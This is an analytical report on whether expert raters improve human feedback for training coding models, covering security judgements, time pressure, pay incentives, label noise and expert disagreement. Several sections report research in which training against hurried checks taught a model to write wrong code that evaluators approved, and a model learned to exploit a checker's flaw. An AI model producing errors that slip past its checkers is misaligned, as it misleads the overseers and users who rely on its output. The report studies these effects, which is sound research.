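The developers correctly picked the safer program in 22.75% of the 207 pairs, or about 47. They called about 153 pairs ties and chose a side on only the other 54 (26.1%), so when they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time. The same calculation works for the other two categories, using the ranges that Liu and colleagues give for uncertain answers.

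| What the developers judged | Score | Called a tie | Right when they chose | "Very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% | 32% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% | 19% |

The developers usually saw a difference in efficiency between programs, but quite often picked the slower one. On security, they mostly saw no difference between a vulnerable program and a repaired one, and they rarely preferred the vulnerable one.

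A lab that uses such judgements has to decide how to handle ties. If it drops them, it keeps a small set of fairly accurate pairs and pays for almost four comparisons for each pair it keeps. If it makes the developers choose and they guess, its security data will be right 59.7% of the time, the same as the published score. A rule like NVIDIA's, which favours the shorter of two tied answers, could make the data less accurate than that.

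Majority voting probably also made the team miss some insecure programs. If each developer independently noticed the safer program in one pair out of three, at least two of the three would notice it in 26% of pairs, which happens to match how often this team chose a side. At least one would notice it in 70% of pairs. Real pairs differ in difficulty and developers share blind spots, so the true figure is likely below 70%. Still, in some of the 153 ties, one developer may have seen the flaw and been outvoted.

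The developers' confidence ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem. They could rate their confidence as low, high or very high, and none of them chose low in any of the three categories. They reported very high confidence more often on security than on efficiency, although their security score was lower. A developer who carefully compares two programs and finds no difference can feel sure that there isn't one. The rating doesn't distinguish that developer from one who knows what to look for and has ruled it out, so a lab that filtered its data by confidence would keep all of the ties.

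People who write code can be overconfident about security as well. According to Bappy and colleagues, Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A senior rater's confidence deserves no extra weight here, as in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

Some of the ties may have been reasonable, because the benchmark's answers came from a static analyser, which matches patterns and often can't determine how a program will use the result. For example, an analyser may warn about MD5 even when a program uses it only to check whether two files differ by accident, which is harmless, rather than to protect passwords, which is insecure. A developer who calls two such programs equally secure could be right even though the benchmark counts a tie. Analysers also miss some vulnerabilities. Elder and Williams (2022)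 compared several ways of finding vulnerabilities in one application. Static analysis found the most, but people exploring the application by hand found more severe ones, and every method found some that the others missed. A "repaired" program in CodePrefBench may therefore still contain flaws that the analyser missed.

Analyser errors can't explain all the ties. Several language models from 2024 picked the repaired program in more than 97% of the same pairs, so the code usually contained a visible clue. The models may have learned the patterns that analysers warn about without understanding the attack, but those patterns are public, and a developer with security training would know many of them too.

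### Security knowledge or seniority?

Liu and colleagues suggest that "generalist programmers" struggle with security because it needs specialised knowledge. They couldn't test this because their team included no separate group of security specialists.

The closest thing to a test is a preliminary check in *Less is More*. Before the experiment, Braz and colleagues had two security engineers, one with five years of professional security experience and the other with two, review the code without telling them which flaws it contained. Both engineers found both flaws. Among ordinary developers told to focus on security, 46% found the leak and 61% found the use of MD5. Two of these developers chosen at random would both find both flaws between 8% and 21% of the time, depending on how often the developers who found one flaw also found the other. The engineers' success is encouraging, notably because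 one had only two years of experience, but it could be luck.

In the 2021 experiment, people who were familiar with vulnerabilities, had taken a security course or kept up with security news found the SQL injection more often. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, none of these had a clear effect of its own, and neither did having a job that includes looking for vulnerabilities. Together with the freelancers' results, this suggests that a loosely defined security credential doesn't predict who will catch insecure code much better than a senior title does. The useful knowledge is more specific, such as knowing what happens when a user enters a negative number of days off to buy.

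Extra pay for general seniority therefore looks like one of the weaker ways for a lab to spend a fixed budget on better security ratings. A better first step is to ask raters to consider security, which is free and had the largest measured effect. The lab could then pay more to raters who have shown that they catch the kinds of vulnerabilities its tasks involve. To identify those raters, it would need gold tasks about security, which should include the types of vulnerability that Chromium OS reviewers most often missed, such as faulty input checks and weak access control. A test made up of dangerous functions and SQL injection would mostly reward raters for recognising textbook cases.

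The same gold tasks could show how much seniority matters for catching insecure code. A study would need about 194 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between years of experience and detection rate. Each rater would need to complete enough tasks to give a stable score, and their experience would need to vary enough to avoid range restriction. Academic researchers have struggled to recruit that many developers for a single experiment, but Project Marlin had about 1,000.

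## What happens when expert raters work under time pressure?

A rater who knows how symbolic links work still needs a few minutes to think of testing the "/safedir" function with one. OpenAI's contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each review, but many vendors pay or track raters in ways that make a review that long expensive for someone. If experts stop using their knowledge when they hurry, a lab that pays extra for their credentials gets little in return.

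### Where the pressure comes from

The most detailed account of time limits is a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union that represents contractors on Google projects, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. About a third said that every week they skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason.

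A rater at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra minutes. A former Outlier rater said tasks on some projects expired after a maximum time, such as an hour, and that anyone who ran over earned nothing for that hour. None of the report's accounts of time limits concern code; the others come from people who checked facts or rated search results. The survey's median wage was $15 an hour, far below what most vendors advertise for programmers, who can more easily quit over a bad time limit. The union and worker networks helped circulate the survey, so it probably reached many people with complaints.

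In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes similar conditions on a project that involved matching images and reviewing AI output. The vendor required surveillance software on Salomons's laptop. If a task ran over its expected time, the system gave it to someone else, however good the work was. The project ended with an automated email in the middle of the night.

The way vendors pay coders gives them better-documented reasons to hurry. Snorkel AI's *Join our expert community* invites software engineers to "get paid for your expertise, not your hours", and the engineers on Project Marlin earned $280 per task. A job-board listing, *ML Engineer (Coding Agent Experience)*, offers $400 per accepted task for reviewing and comparing the work of coding agents. The project runs in sprints of 12 to 24 hours, and places are first come, first served. Parsewave's *Freelance Haskell devs wanted* offers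 $80 for a coding task that takes about two hours on average, or $90 for a strong one.

Raters also have reason to earn what they can while a project lasts. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that contractors on Musen, a Mercor project that analysed videos for Meta, expected work until December, but the project ended suddenly. Longreads quotes the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whom four platforms hired and dropped on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor said it tries to give "as much notice as possible" of changes. Those cases come from video and writing work. For engineers, Mercor's *Exceptional Software Engineers (Coding Agent Experience)* confirms only that projects start on short notice, although Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls the well-paid work of professionals, including coders, precarious.

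### What a second hour is worth

An engineer who spends a second hour looking for subtle bugs on a $280 task earns half as much per hour, because the fee is fixed. The second hour pays only if it makes the vendor more likely to accept the work.

Suppose the vendor pays only for the tasks it accepts, and accepts 85% of those that took one hour, 95% of those that took two and 97% of those that took three.

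| Hours spent | Hourly rate if accepted | Expected pay for the task | Value of the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $280 | $238 | $238 |
| 2 | $140 | $266 | $28 |
| 3 | $93 | $272 | $6 |

An engineer who could earn $70 an hour elsewhere should stop after the first hour, because a second would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points. Acceptance depends on what the vendor's reviewers notice, so an engineer who doesn't think of symbolic links loses no money if the reviewer doesn't think of them either.

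A bonus for quality helps only if it is large enough to cover the time that better work takes. Parsewave's extra $10 would pay for 15 minutes of work at its usual rate of about $40 an hour. That might be enough time for one more round of tests, but hardly enough for a careful second reading.

Raters paid by the hour don't earn less for being careful. In its *Senior Software Engineer* listing, Surge AI offers $100 to $150 an hour or more for building practice environments for coding agents and promises that "quality matters more than speed". But hourly pay also rewards people for working slowly or leaving the clock running. This gives vendors a reason to install tracking software and set expected times, which can bring back time pressure.

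### Ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to showing what hurried checks do to a coding model. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model, to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark with about 34 tests per problem. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a reward that copied how people check programs when they have little time.

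To design that reward, Wen and colleagues watched how their recruited students judged programs. The students relied heavily on their own tests, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 if it didn't. The easiest tests were those that most of the model's earlier programs had passed. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. Passing the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the students' verdicts.

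Ten students then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run each one on inputs of their choice.

| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approvals | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 9 min 0 s | 9 min 18 s |

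The false approval rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both times. Across all the problems, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the model had barely become more accurate. By then the students' verdicts were not much better than chance. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes than before, but with so few people the increase only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

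The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. But they kept testing the kinds of input that the model's training had covered. The following function, which isn't from the experiment, shows how a program can pass such tests. It should return the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list.

```python
def best_run(nums):
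    best = current = 0
    for n in nums:
        current = max(0, current + n)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The function correctly returns 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 8 for `[4, -1, 5]`. It returns 0 for `[-3, -1, -2]`, although the best run is −1 by itself. A rater who tries only two lists of mostly positive numbers will approve it.

In one case from the experiment, a program passed all four of a student's tests and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. It would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of passing four benchmark tests picked at random (0.268⁴ ≈ 0.005). The student's tests were all easy in the same way, so the third and fourth added little to the first two.

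The later programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students who couldn't follow the code relied even more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the full set of tests instead, it misled students far less often.

The ten-minute limit can't by itself explain the jump from 31.3% to 45.7%, because it applied to both sets of programs. The training appears to have made the model better at producing the errors that a quick check misses. The experiment had no group without a time limit, so it's unclear how many of the original mistakes came from hurrying and how many from hard problems. It also had no professional engineers, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of differing ability.

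The students' pay adds a complication. A correct verdict given with full certainty earned $9, a wrong one given with full certainty earned $1, and "unsure" earned $2. For someone with a chance *p* of being right, claiming certainty was worth on average

$$9p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 8p$$

A student who tossed a coin and claimed to be certain could therefore expect $5. One who worked for nine minutes and was right 68.7% of the time could expect about $6.50, and the extra $1.50 amounts to roughly $10 an hour. The students nevertheless used nearly all of their time, and after the training they marked many of the wrong programs as correct with only 75% confidence. They evidently cared about more than pay, perhaps because they took pride in the work or knew that the researchers were monitoring it. Professional raters may be equally conscientious, so although the table of $280 tasks shows what an engineer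 gains by rushing, it can't tell us how many do.

### Was the training realistic?

After examining the experiment's code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the training may explain much of the result. About a third of the programming problems were too long for the model's input limit, so the software cut off their endings, which sometimes contained details the model needed. The software also limited each answer to 384 tokens (fragments of text), or roughly 40 lines of Python. This could favour dense programs, because longer ones lose their endings and fail the tests. If so, some of the tangled code that confused the students came from the length limit rather than from the simulated hurried checking.

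Chandna and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from another part of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and different people judged its arguments. The model saw so little of each story that, in nearly nine cases out of ten, it couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and changed the instructions. The model's accuracy then rose to over 70%, and it no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the accuracy gain mostly disappeared, but the original problem didn't come back, so cutting the stories was not enough to cause it.

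Wen and his co-authors stand by their conclusion. They replied that they had made the rewards flawed on purpose, to imitate supervision by people who don't have time to check everything. They also noted that popular training software often cuts off long text, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people.

The critique doesn't undermine the most useful measurements for ratings of code. The ten students approved far more wrong programs after the training, and the benchmark's tests show that those programs were wrong. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cut-off text explained most of the effect on programming. It is still uncertain how large the effect would be at a lab that gives its model the whole problem and enough room to answer.

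### Experiments on speed

Research on code inspection gives a rough idea of how fast reviewers can work before they miss more defects. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed records from a course in which programmers log their time and check their own work. They found that code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower were effective, catching more than half of the defects. Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), published by a company that sells reviewing software, studied about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average.

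At 200 lines an hour, a rater can cover about 33 lines in ten minutes. Reading two rival versions of a 200-line change would take two hours, so a $280 task would pay $140 an hour before counting any time spent writing.

Neither study randomly assigned people a speed. A reviewer may go quickly because the code is simple and has few defects, which would make speed look more harmful than it is. The programmers in the course were also checking their own code, so they didn't have to work out what a stranger had intended.

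In an experiment reported in *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had 54 students review software requirements (a written description of what a program should do) and design test cases, sometimes under time pressure and sometimes without it. Time pressure increased how much students achieved per hour on both tasks, by 0.65 standard deviations for reviewing and 1.28 for designing tests. If productivity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen hurried reviewer would outpace an unhurried one about 68% of the time, and a hurried test designer would do so about 82% of the time.

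The hurried students did not find significantly less in total, although a study of this size could miss a modest drop. The researchers recommend moderate pressure, for limited periods, on well-structured, straightforward tasks. Rating a small, self-contained function might qualify, but looking for an unfamiliar attack in a large change probably wouldn't.

In *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013), 130 students tested software by hand, some with two hours and others with as long as they wanted. Together, five testers with two hours each found 71% more defects than one tester without a time limit who spent 9.9 hours. This suggests that one person's later hours add less than a fresh person's first two. It doesn't show that hurrying improved anyone's judgement, because five people notice different things.

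Counting defects per hour can make hurried work look better than it is, because raters find the easy defects first. Suppose a program has ten bugs, and a rater finds three in 15 minutes or six in an hour. The hurried rater finds bugs at twice the rate but leaves seven in the program instead of four. A software company can often accept that because later testing will catch some of them. But a lab that trains on the rating has no later stage to correct it, and the bugs found in the second half-hour are likely to resemble the subtle ones that today's models still produce. In Mozilla's records, reviewers with more requests waiting missed slightly more bugs, which also suggests that high hourly productivity can hide missed bugs.

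### Shortcuts that experts take

Wen's students tested easy inputs and looked first for code likely to crash on unusual ones, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. This was sensible because a quick look can reveal such an error. The trained model made fewer of these obvious mistakes, so the students learned less from the same check.

A second shortcut is to stop after finding one or two problems. OpenAI's contractors wrote short reviews even though they weren't rushed, so a longer time limit alone might not help. A lab may also need to pay raters for each real problem they find.

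Raters can also judge an answer by how well it is written. Kabir and colleagues (2023), in *Who Answers It Better?*, asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers on Stack Overflow. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, largely because they were thorough and well phrased. The study didn't compare hurried people with unhurried ones, but time pressure would plausibly make raters rely more on the quality of the writing, because they can see it at once, while checking whether an answer is right takes work.

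Style would have been an unusually good guide in Wen's experiment, because the later programs were harder to read and were wrong more often than they appeared to be. A rater who rejected tangled code would have avoided some of the false approvals. But labs can't count on this, because if raters reward neat code, training will produce neat code whether or not it works.

The quickest shortcut is to ask a chatbot. A rater who gives a $280 task to an AI model and tidies up its answer in 15 minutes earns $1,120 an hour. Wen and colleagues hired 20 people for their programming study and kept only ten after a trial of ten programs each. Some of those they dropped had submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's. Others had been careless, for instance running a test in the wrong format and then calling the program faulty. The researchers also disabled copying in their software so that nobody could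 paste a program into ChatGPT. They don't say how many people they dropped for each reason, but answers that looked like ChatGPT's appeared in a small group that knew somebody was checking its work.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical research, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. Those workers were neither experts nor coders, and chatbots are well suited to summarising. But chatbots are now well suited to rating code too, so there is little reason to think engineers are less tempted to use one.

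Managers sometimes suggest that raters use AI. Andrew Lauzon, who rated AI output for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic, recalled an instruction to ask Google's Gemini model instead of spending an hour on research, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Lauzon said the aim was to collect as many ratings as possible. By contrast, Outsource Accelerator reports that contractors work under time-tracking software meant to stop them from "using AI to critique AI", though the contractor in its account edits videos. Such software can record activity on a work laptop, but not on a separate phone.

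A chatbot's verdict isn't necessarily worse than the rater's own. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, AI critics found more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and models have improved greatly since. But the lab believes the verdict is an independent human opinion, when it may come from a model much like the one it is training, with many of the same blind spots.

### Whether expertise protects raters from hurrying

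None of these experiments gave experienced and inexperienced raters the same code under different time limits. *Time Pressure* looked for signs that knowledge changed the effect of pressure and found none, but its participants were all students, who may have known too little or been too similar for a difference to appear.

Expertise should help with familiar problems. An engineer who has seen SQL injection many times can spot it within seconds, so a ten-minute limit hardly affects their review, while a beginner who has to work out what the query does might run out of time. The advantage is likely to be smaller for flaws such as the negative number of holiday days, where even an experienced reviewer has to think up the attack, and for code that depends on an unfamiliar library.

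A flat fee gives senior engineers a stronger financial incentive to hurry, because they can earn more elsewhere. On a $280 task, an engineer who could earn $40 an hour elsewhere gains from working a second hour only if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 14 percentage points. For an engineer who could earn $150, the increase has to exceed 54 points. Stopping early does less harm if senior engineers find as much in one hour as juniors find in two, which they may, but the previous sections give little reason to assume that senior engineers in general find more.

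Time limits can also stop a vendor from using its raters' expertise. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters who lacked the "critical expertise" to judge a specialised answer to pass it to someone more knowledgeable. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. One worker with a PhD, recruited as a biology specialist, reported doing almost entirely the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. If a coding project adopted the same policy, the lab would pay a specialist's rate for a database engineer with ten minutes and an unfamiliar cryptography library to rate the comments and variable names.

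## Does more expert feedback produce a better model?

A lab pays specialists to help it build a better model, but their ratings affect that model only through a reward model, which combines each specialist's choices with thousands of others. Some kinds of mistake mostly cancel out when these choices are combined, but others remain however many ratings the lab buys. Halving the raters' error rate could therefore improve the model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which mistakes disappear.

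### Mistakes that more labels can fix

Suppose raters would prefer the better of two answers with probability *p*, and accidents such as misreading a line then flip a share *e* of their labels. A label favours the better answer if the rater preferred it and no accident happened, or if the rater preferred the worse answer and an accident reversed the label. Adding the two gives

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e$$

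With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, the result is 0.74. The better answer still wins most comparisons, so the reward model can still learn the right order. But its margin over 50% shrinks from 40 points to 24, a factor of 1 − 2*e*. Chance variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring the smaller margin equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times here.

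*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an upper limit on a trained model's error that grows in the same way with the rate of flipped labels. The proof covers a training method that corrects for a known flip rate, so the last column below is a rough guide for ordinary training.

| Labels flipped | How often the better answer wins | Difference in reward | Labels needed |
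|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 | 25× |

Better raters are most valuable where the current ones are close to guessing. Reducing the rate of accidental errors from 40% to 30% makes each label worth four of the old ones, while reducing it from 20% to 10% makes each worth about 1.8.

The third column shows a side effect that extra labels don't fix. An ordinary reward model makes no allowance for accidental labels, so it learns a smaller difference between good and bad answers. That can reverse a ranking if raters slip more often on one quality than on another. Suppose a program's reward is the sum of 2.2 for being correct and 1.4 for being tidy, so a messy program that works outscores a tidy one that doesn't. If accidents flip 20% of the labels about correctness, which is hard to check,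 and none of those about tidiness, which is visible at once, the model learns a reward of only 1.0 for correctness and scores the tidy, broken program higher.

### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

In experiments, models tolerate random labeling mistakes rather well. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), a chat model trained directly on preference pairs from Anthropic won 84.5% of comparisons when trained on the original labels, 81.8% after the researchers flipped 20% of them, and 79.6% after they flipped 40%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports modest drops in performance while fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, but drops of 20 to 30 points for each additional 10% of labels that were wrong beyond 40%.

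Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on code. They trained small models on 374 short Python problems, using test results as the reward, and inverted some of the results at random. When they inverted every result for a problem at once, the main model's score fell by no more than about one point at error rates up to 20%, by two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

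Inverting results for individual programs or tests did more damage. At an error rate of only 10%, the best scores fell by 3 to 5 points, although most of these comparisons are based on one or two training runs. These errors are more like those of contract raters, because a tired rater usually misjudges one program rather than every program written for a request. The models still gained nearly nine-tenths as much as they would have with accurate feedback.

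It also matters whether the mistakes are false approvals or false rejections. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained a smaller model on about 10,000 Python problems with a simulated faulty checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model solved 20.8% of new problems after accurate feedback, 16.0% when the checker mainly rejected correct programs, and 14.6% when an equally unreliable checker mainly approved wrong ones. Labs therefore have most to gain from raters who make fewer false approvals.

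Both coding experiments used automatic checks instead of people, and neither had a reward model between the checks and the main model, so their percentages may not carry over to contract raters. But they suggest that if raters' mistakes are random, a lab shouldn't expect a 10-point improvement in raters' accuracy to improve the model by anywhere near 10 points.

### Mistakes that more labels make permanent

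Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones, but more labels won't reveal a flaw that raters can't see. If two programs differ only in a security hole that no rater notices, raters will choose each program about half the time, and the reward model will learn that the two are equally good, however many labels are collected. If the insecure program is also shorter and raters lean towards it for that reason, more labels will make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

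How many raters have to notice the hole before the safe program wins? Suppose a share *k* of raters notice it and always choose the safe program, while the others choose the insecure one with probability *q*. The safe program wins with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*), which exceeds one half when

$$k > \frac{q - 0.5}{q}$$

| How often the other raters pick the insecure program | Share of raters who have to notice the hole |
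|---|---|
| 50% | Any |
| 60% | More than 17% |
| 80% | More than 38% |
| 100% | More than 50% |

This produces a threshold. If raters who miss the flaw pick the insecure program 80% of the time, raising the share who notice it from 20% to 30% still leaves most raters choosing the insecure program. At 40%, most choose the safe one. A lab could hire 50% more specialists and see little change in which programs its reward model prefers, then hire a few more and see a large change. Adding expertise can therefore improve the model less than proportionally or much more, depending on where the lab starts.

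Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of feedback errors matters more than their rate, and that the worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". The model trained on this feedback was 0.6% accurate, compared with 85.6% after accurate feedback. When the checker approved answers containing the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit the error. Human raters wouldn't approve code because of a stray word, but they might consistently approve it because of confident comments or a familiar-looking path check.

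*Impact of Preference Noise*, however, compares three kinds of noise added to labels and finds that they do about equal harm at the same rate. This result could differ from the other evidence because noise that researchers add may not reproduce a blind spot that a model can exploit.

The errors a rater misses also depend on which model wrote the code. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If human raters show a similar pattern, gold tasks built from last year's model will overstate how well they judge this year's. A vendor that wants to know whether its experts are still worth their premium has to keep making new gold tasks.

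### When experts disagree

In the comparisons discussed so far, one of the two answers was better, and a rater who chose the other was wrong. But experts often disagree about code because they want different things.

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the preferences of experts and models can differ. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair were meant to solve the same problem but differed in how many comments they had, how far they split the work into separate functions, how readable they were, or how much computing they needed. A survey of 25 engineers hired through Upwork supported the choice of these four qualities.

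The 73 raters had backgrounds in software engineering and degrees in computer science. To qualify, each had to correctly identify which program had more of a given quality in all eight trial pairs. Three raters then judged each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. They earned about €14 an hour and were expected to judge about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds.

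Two people judging the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If everyone had picked numbers at random, with each equally likely, the average would have been 1.94. The gap was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for comments, at 1.93. An average like this doesn't show whether the raters were careless or were careful but had opposite tastes. Mokhova and colleagues left out the usual agreement statistics because they didn't think the questions had right answers. Either way, raters with credentials and a perfect score on the entry test didn't share a view of how many comments a program should have.

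Five AI models also rated the pairs. Their scores were between 1.25 and 1.89 points from the average of the three people. An average is easier to match than one person's score, so this doesn't show that some models agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. For example, three people who answer 0, 2 and 5 are 3.3 points apart on average but only 1.8 points from their mean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to ordering the pairs as people did, but its rank correlation was only 0.45. GPT-5 mini used the scale much as people did overall but often disagreed with them about particular pairs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

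Some of the experts' disagreement in this study is closer to error than to taste. One problem asked for the longest sequence of letters that two strings share in the same order. The first program tried possibilities without saving earlier results, and the second stored them in a table. For two 20-letter strings with no letters in common, the first method takes about 276 billion function calls, while the second fills in about 400 table entries. The three experts gave this pair scores of 2, 3 and 5, which range from a slight preference for the slow program to a strong preference for the fast one. The slow program would be a defect in most software, though it might be acceptable in a lesson on recursion.

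A lab can often separate the two kinds of disagreement by showing both raters a case in which the program fails. That should settle an argument about whether the code works, but not one about the code's comments. Scoring correctness separately from overall preference also helps.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements between raters in two sets of ratings of general chat. Style, complexity or an unclear request contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% in one set and 24% in the other. Errors probably contribute to a larger share of disagreements about code. These percentages also exclude mistakes that every rater missed.

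Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models predicted a clear winner even for pairs people disagreed on. The main model can therefore learn one group's taste as though everyone shared it. A lab that replaces junior raters with senior ones may get a model that writes for senior engineers, with fewer explanations than a beginner needs. Whether the lab sees that as an improvement might depend on its customers.

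*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats some rating work as gathering evidence about objective matters, and expertise is a natural reason to choose a rater for that work. Whether a program leaks passwords is an objective matter. The right number of comments is mostly not objective, although someone who has maintained other people's code for years may know which comments turn out to be useful.

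Longer guidelines won't necessarily make experts agree. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied experts who evaluated proposals. The experts relied partly on criteria they couldn't fully state, and their judgements changed over time. Giving an AI model their stated criteria didn't always help it match their judgements. The model matched them more easily on questions that could be answered from a proposal's text than on those that required outside knowledge or a value judgement.

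### What NVIDIA's engineers taught its reward models

HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the few public datasets that documents both who rated the code (software engineers) and the results of training on their ratings. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of the dataset and tested how often each could pick the correct program from a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

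| Ratings used for training | Code questions in RM-Bench | Coding questions in JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Science and mathematics only | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| General requests only | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| All parts of the dataset | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| All parts except code | 68.4% | 71.4% |

The reward model trained only on engineers' ratings of code was worse at recognising correct code than one trained on science and mathematics graduates' ratings of answers in their own subjects. Removing the engineers' ratings from the full dataset didn't lower either score. The JudgeBench figures are all multiples of 1/42, which implies that there were only 42 questions and that the 12-point gap between the first two rows is a difference of only five questions.

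Wang and colleagues think their instructions about comments and coding style may be responsible, because the benchmarks measure only correctness. Results from RM-Bench support this explanation. Across all subjects, the code-only reward model chose correctly 94.0% of the time when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time when the wrong answer was. It had apparently learned to reward answers that look good, like the tidy but broken program in the earlier example. The engineers may have known which programs worked, but they recorded only an overall preference, and the reward model could not infer their reasons from it.

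The ratings may still have helped the main model. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using a reward model built from the general, science and coding ratings. Llama's score on the coding part of WildBench, a set of requests from real users, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. It reached 57.6 when trained with an older NVIDIA reward model, which was built on data that left out coding requests.

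The experiment doesn't show how much of the extra 4.4 points is due to the engineers, because the newer reward model also learned from more than three times as many comparisons, and the main model was trained on a different set of requests in each case. No version of the experiment had less qualified people rate the same programs. Wang and colleagues argue that specialists' ratings must be valuable because leading labs still pay for them. This shows that labs believe in expertise, but they may not have measured its effect.

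OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, which varied the task but not the raters, offers indirect evidence. McAleese and colleagues trained some versions only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, so the contractors had no known bug to check the critiques against. Those versions did far worse. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less often without a known bug, which produced a poorer reward model. The unmodified code also contained fewer serious bugs, so lower agreement may not fully explain the result. Even so, giving ordinary raters a reference answer could be another way to get some of the reliability that labs hope to get by hiring credentialed raters.

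### The missing experiment

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to compare final models, and no one appears to have since published such a comparison to test the effect of raters' expertise. Wen's experiment had a similar design, but it varied the tests used in training rather than the raters.

Outside coding, researchers already have suitable data. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, each rated by two people with graduate degrees in a relevant field and two crowdworkers. Someone could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', then compare them on questions with known answers. *ResponseRank* had a different aim, so it used one of the four labels at random and tested its models against the majority vote. A study of expertise would need a better standard, because a majority can outvote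 an expert who is right.

A small version for code needn't cost much by a lab's standards. If two groups of raters each judged the same 9,000 pairs of short programs at ten minutes a pair, each group would work 1,500 hours. At the two rates AfterQuery advertises, the less experienced group would cost $75,000 and the more experienced one $112,500, before the vendor's fee. Training small models would add little, since each run in the study by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 hours on a high-end chip. The lab could spend the $37,500 difference on extra labels from the cheaper group and train a third model on those, to test whether expertise improves a model more than additional labels do for the same money.

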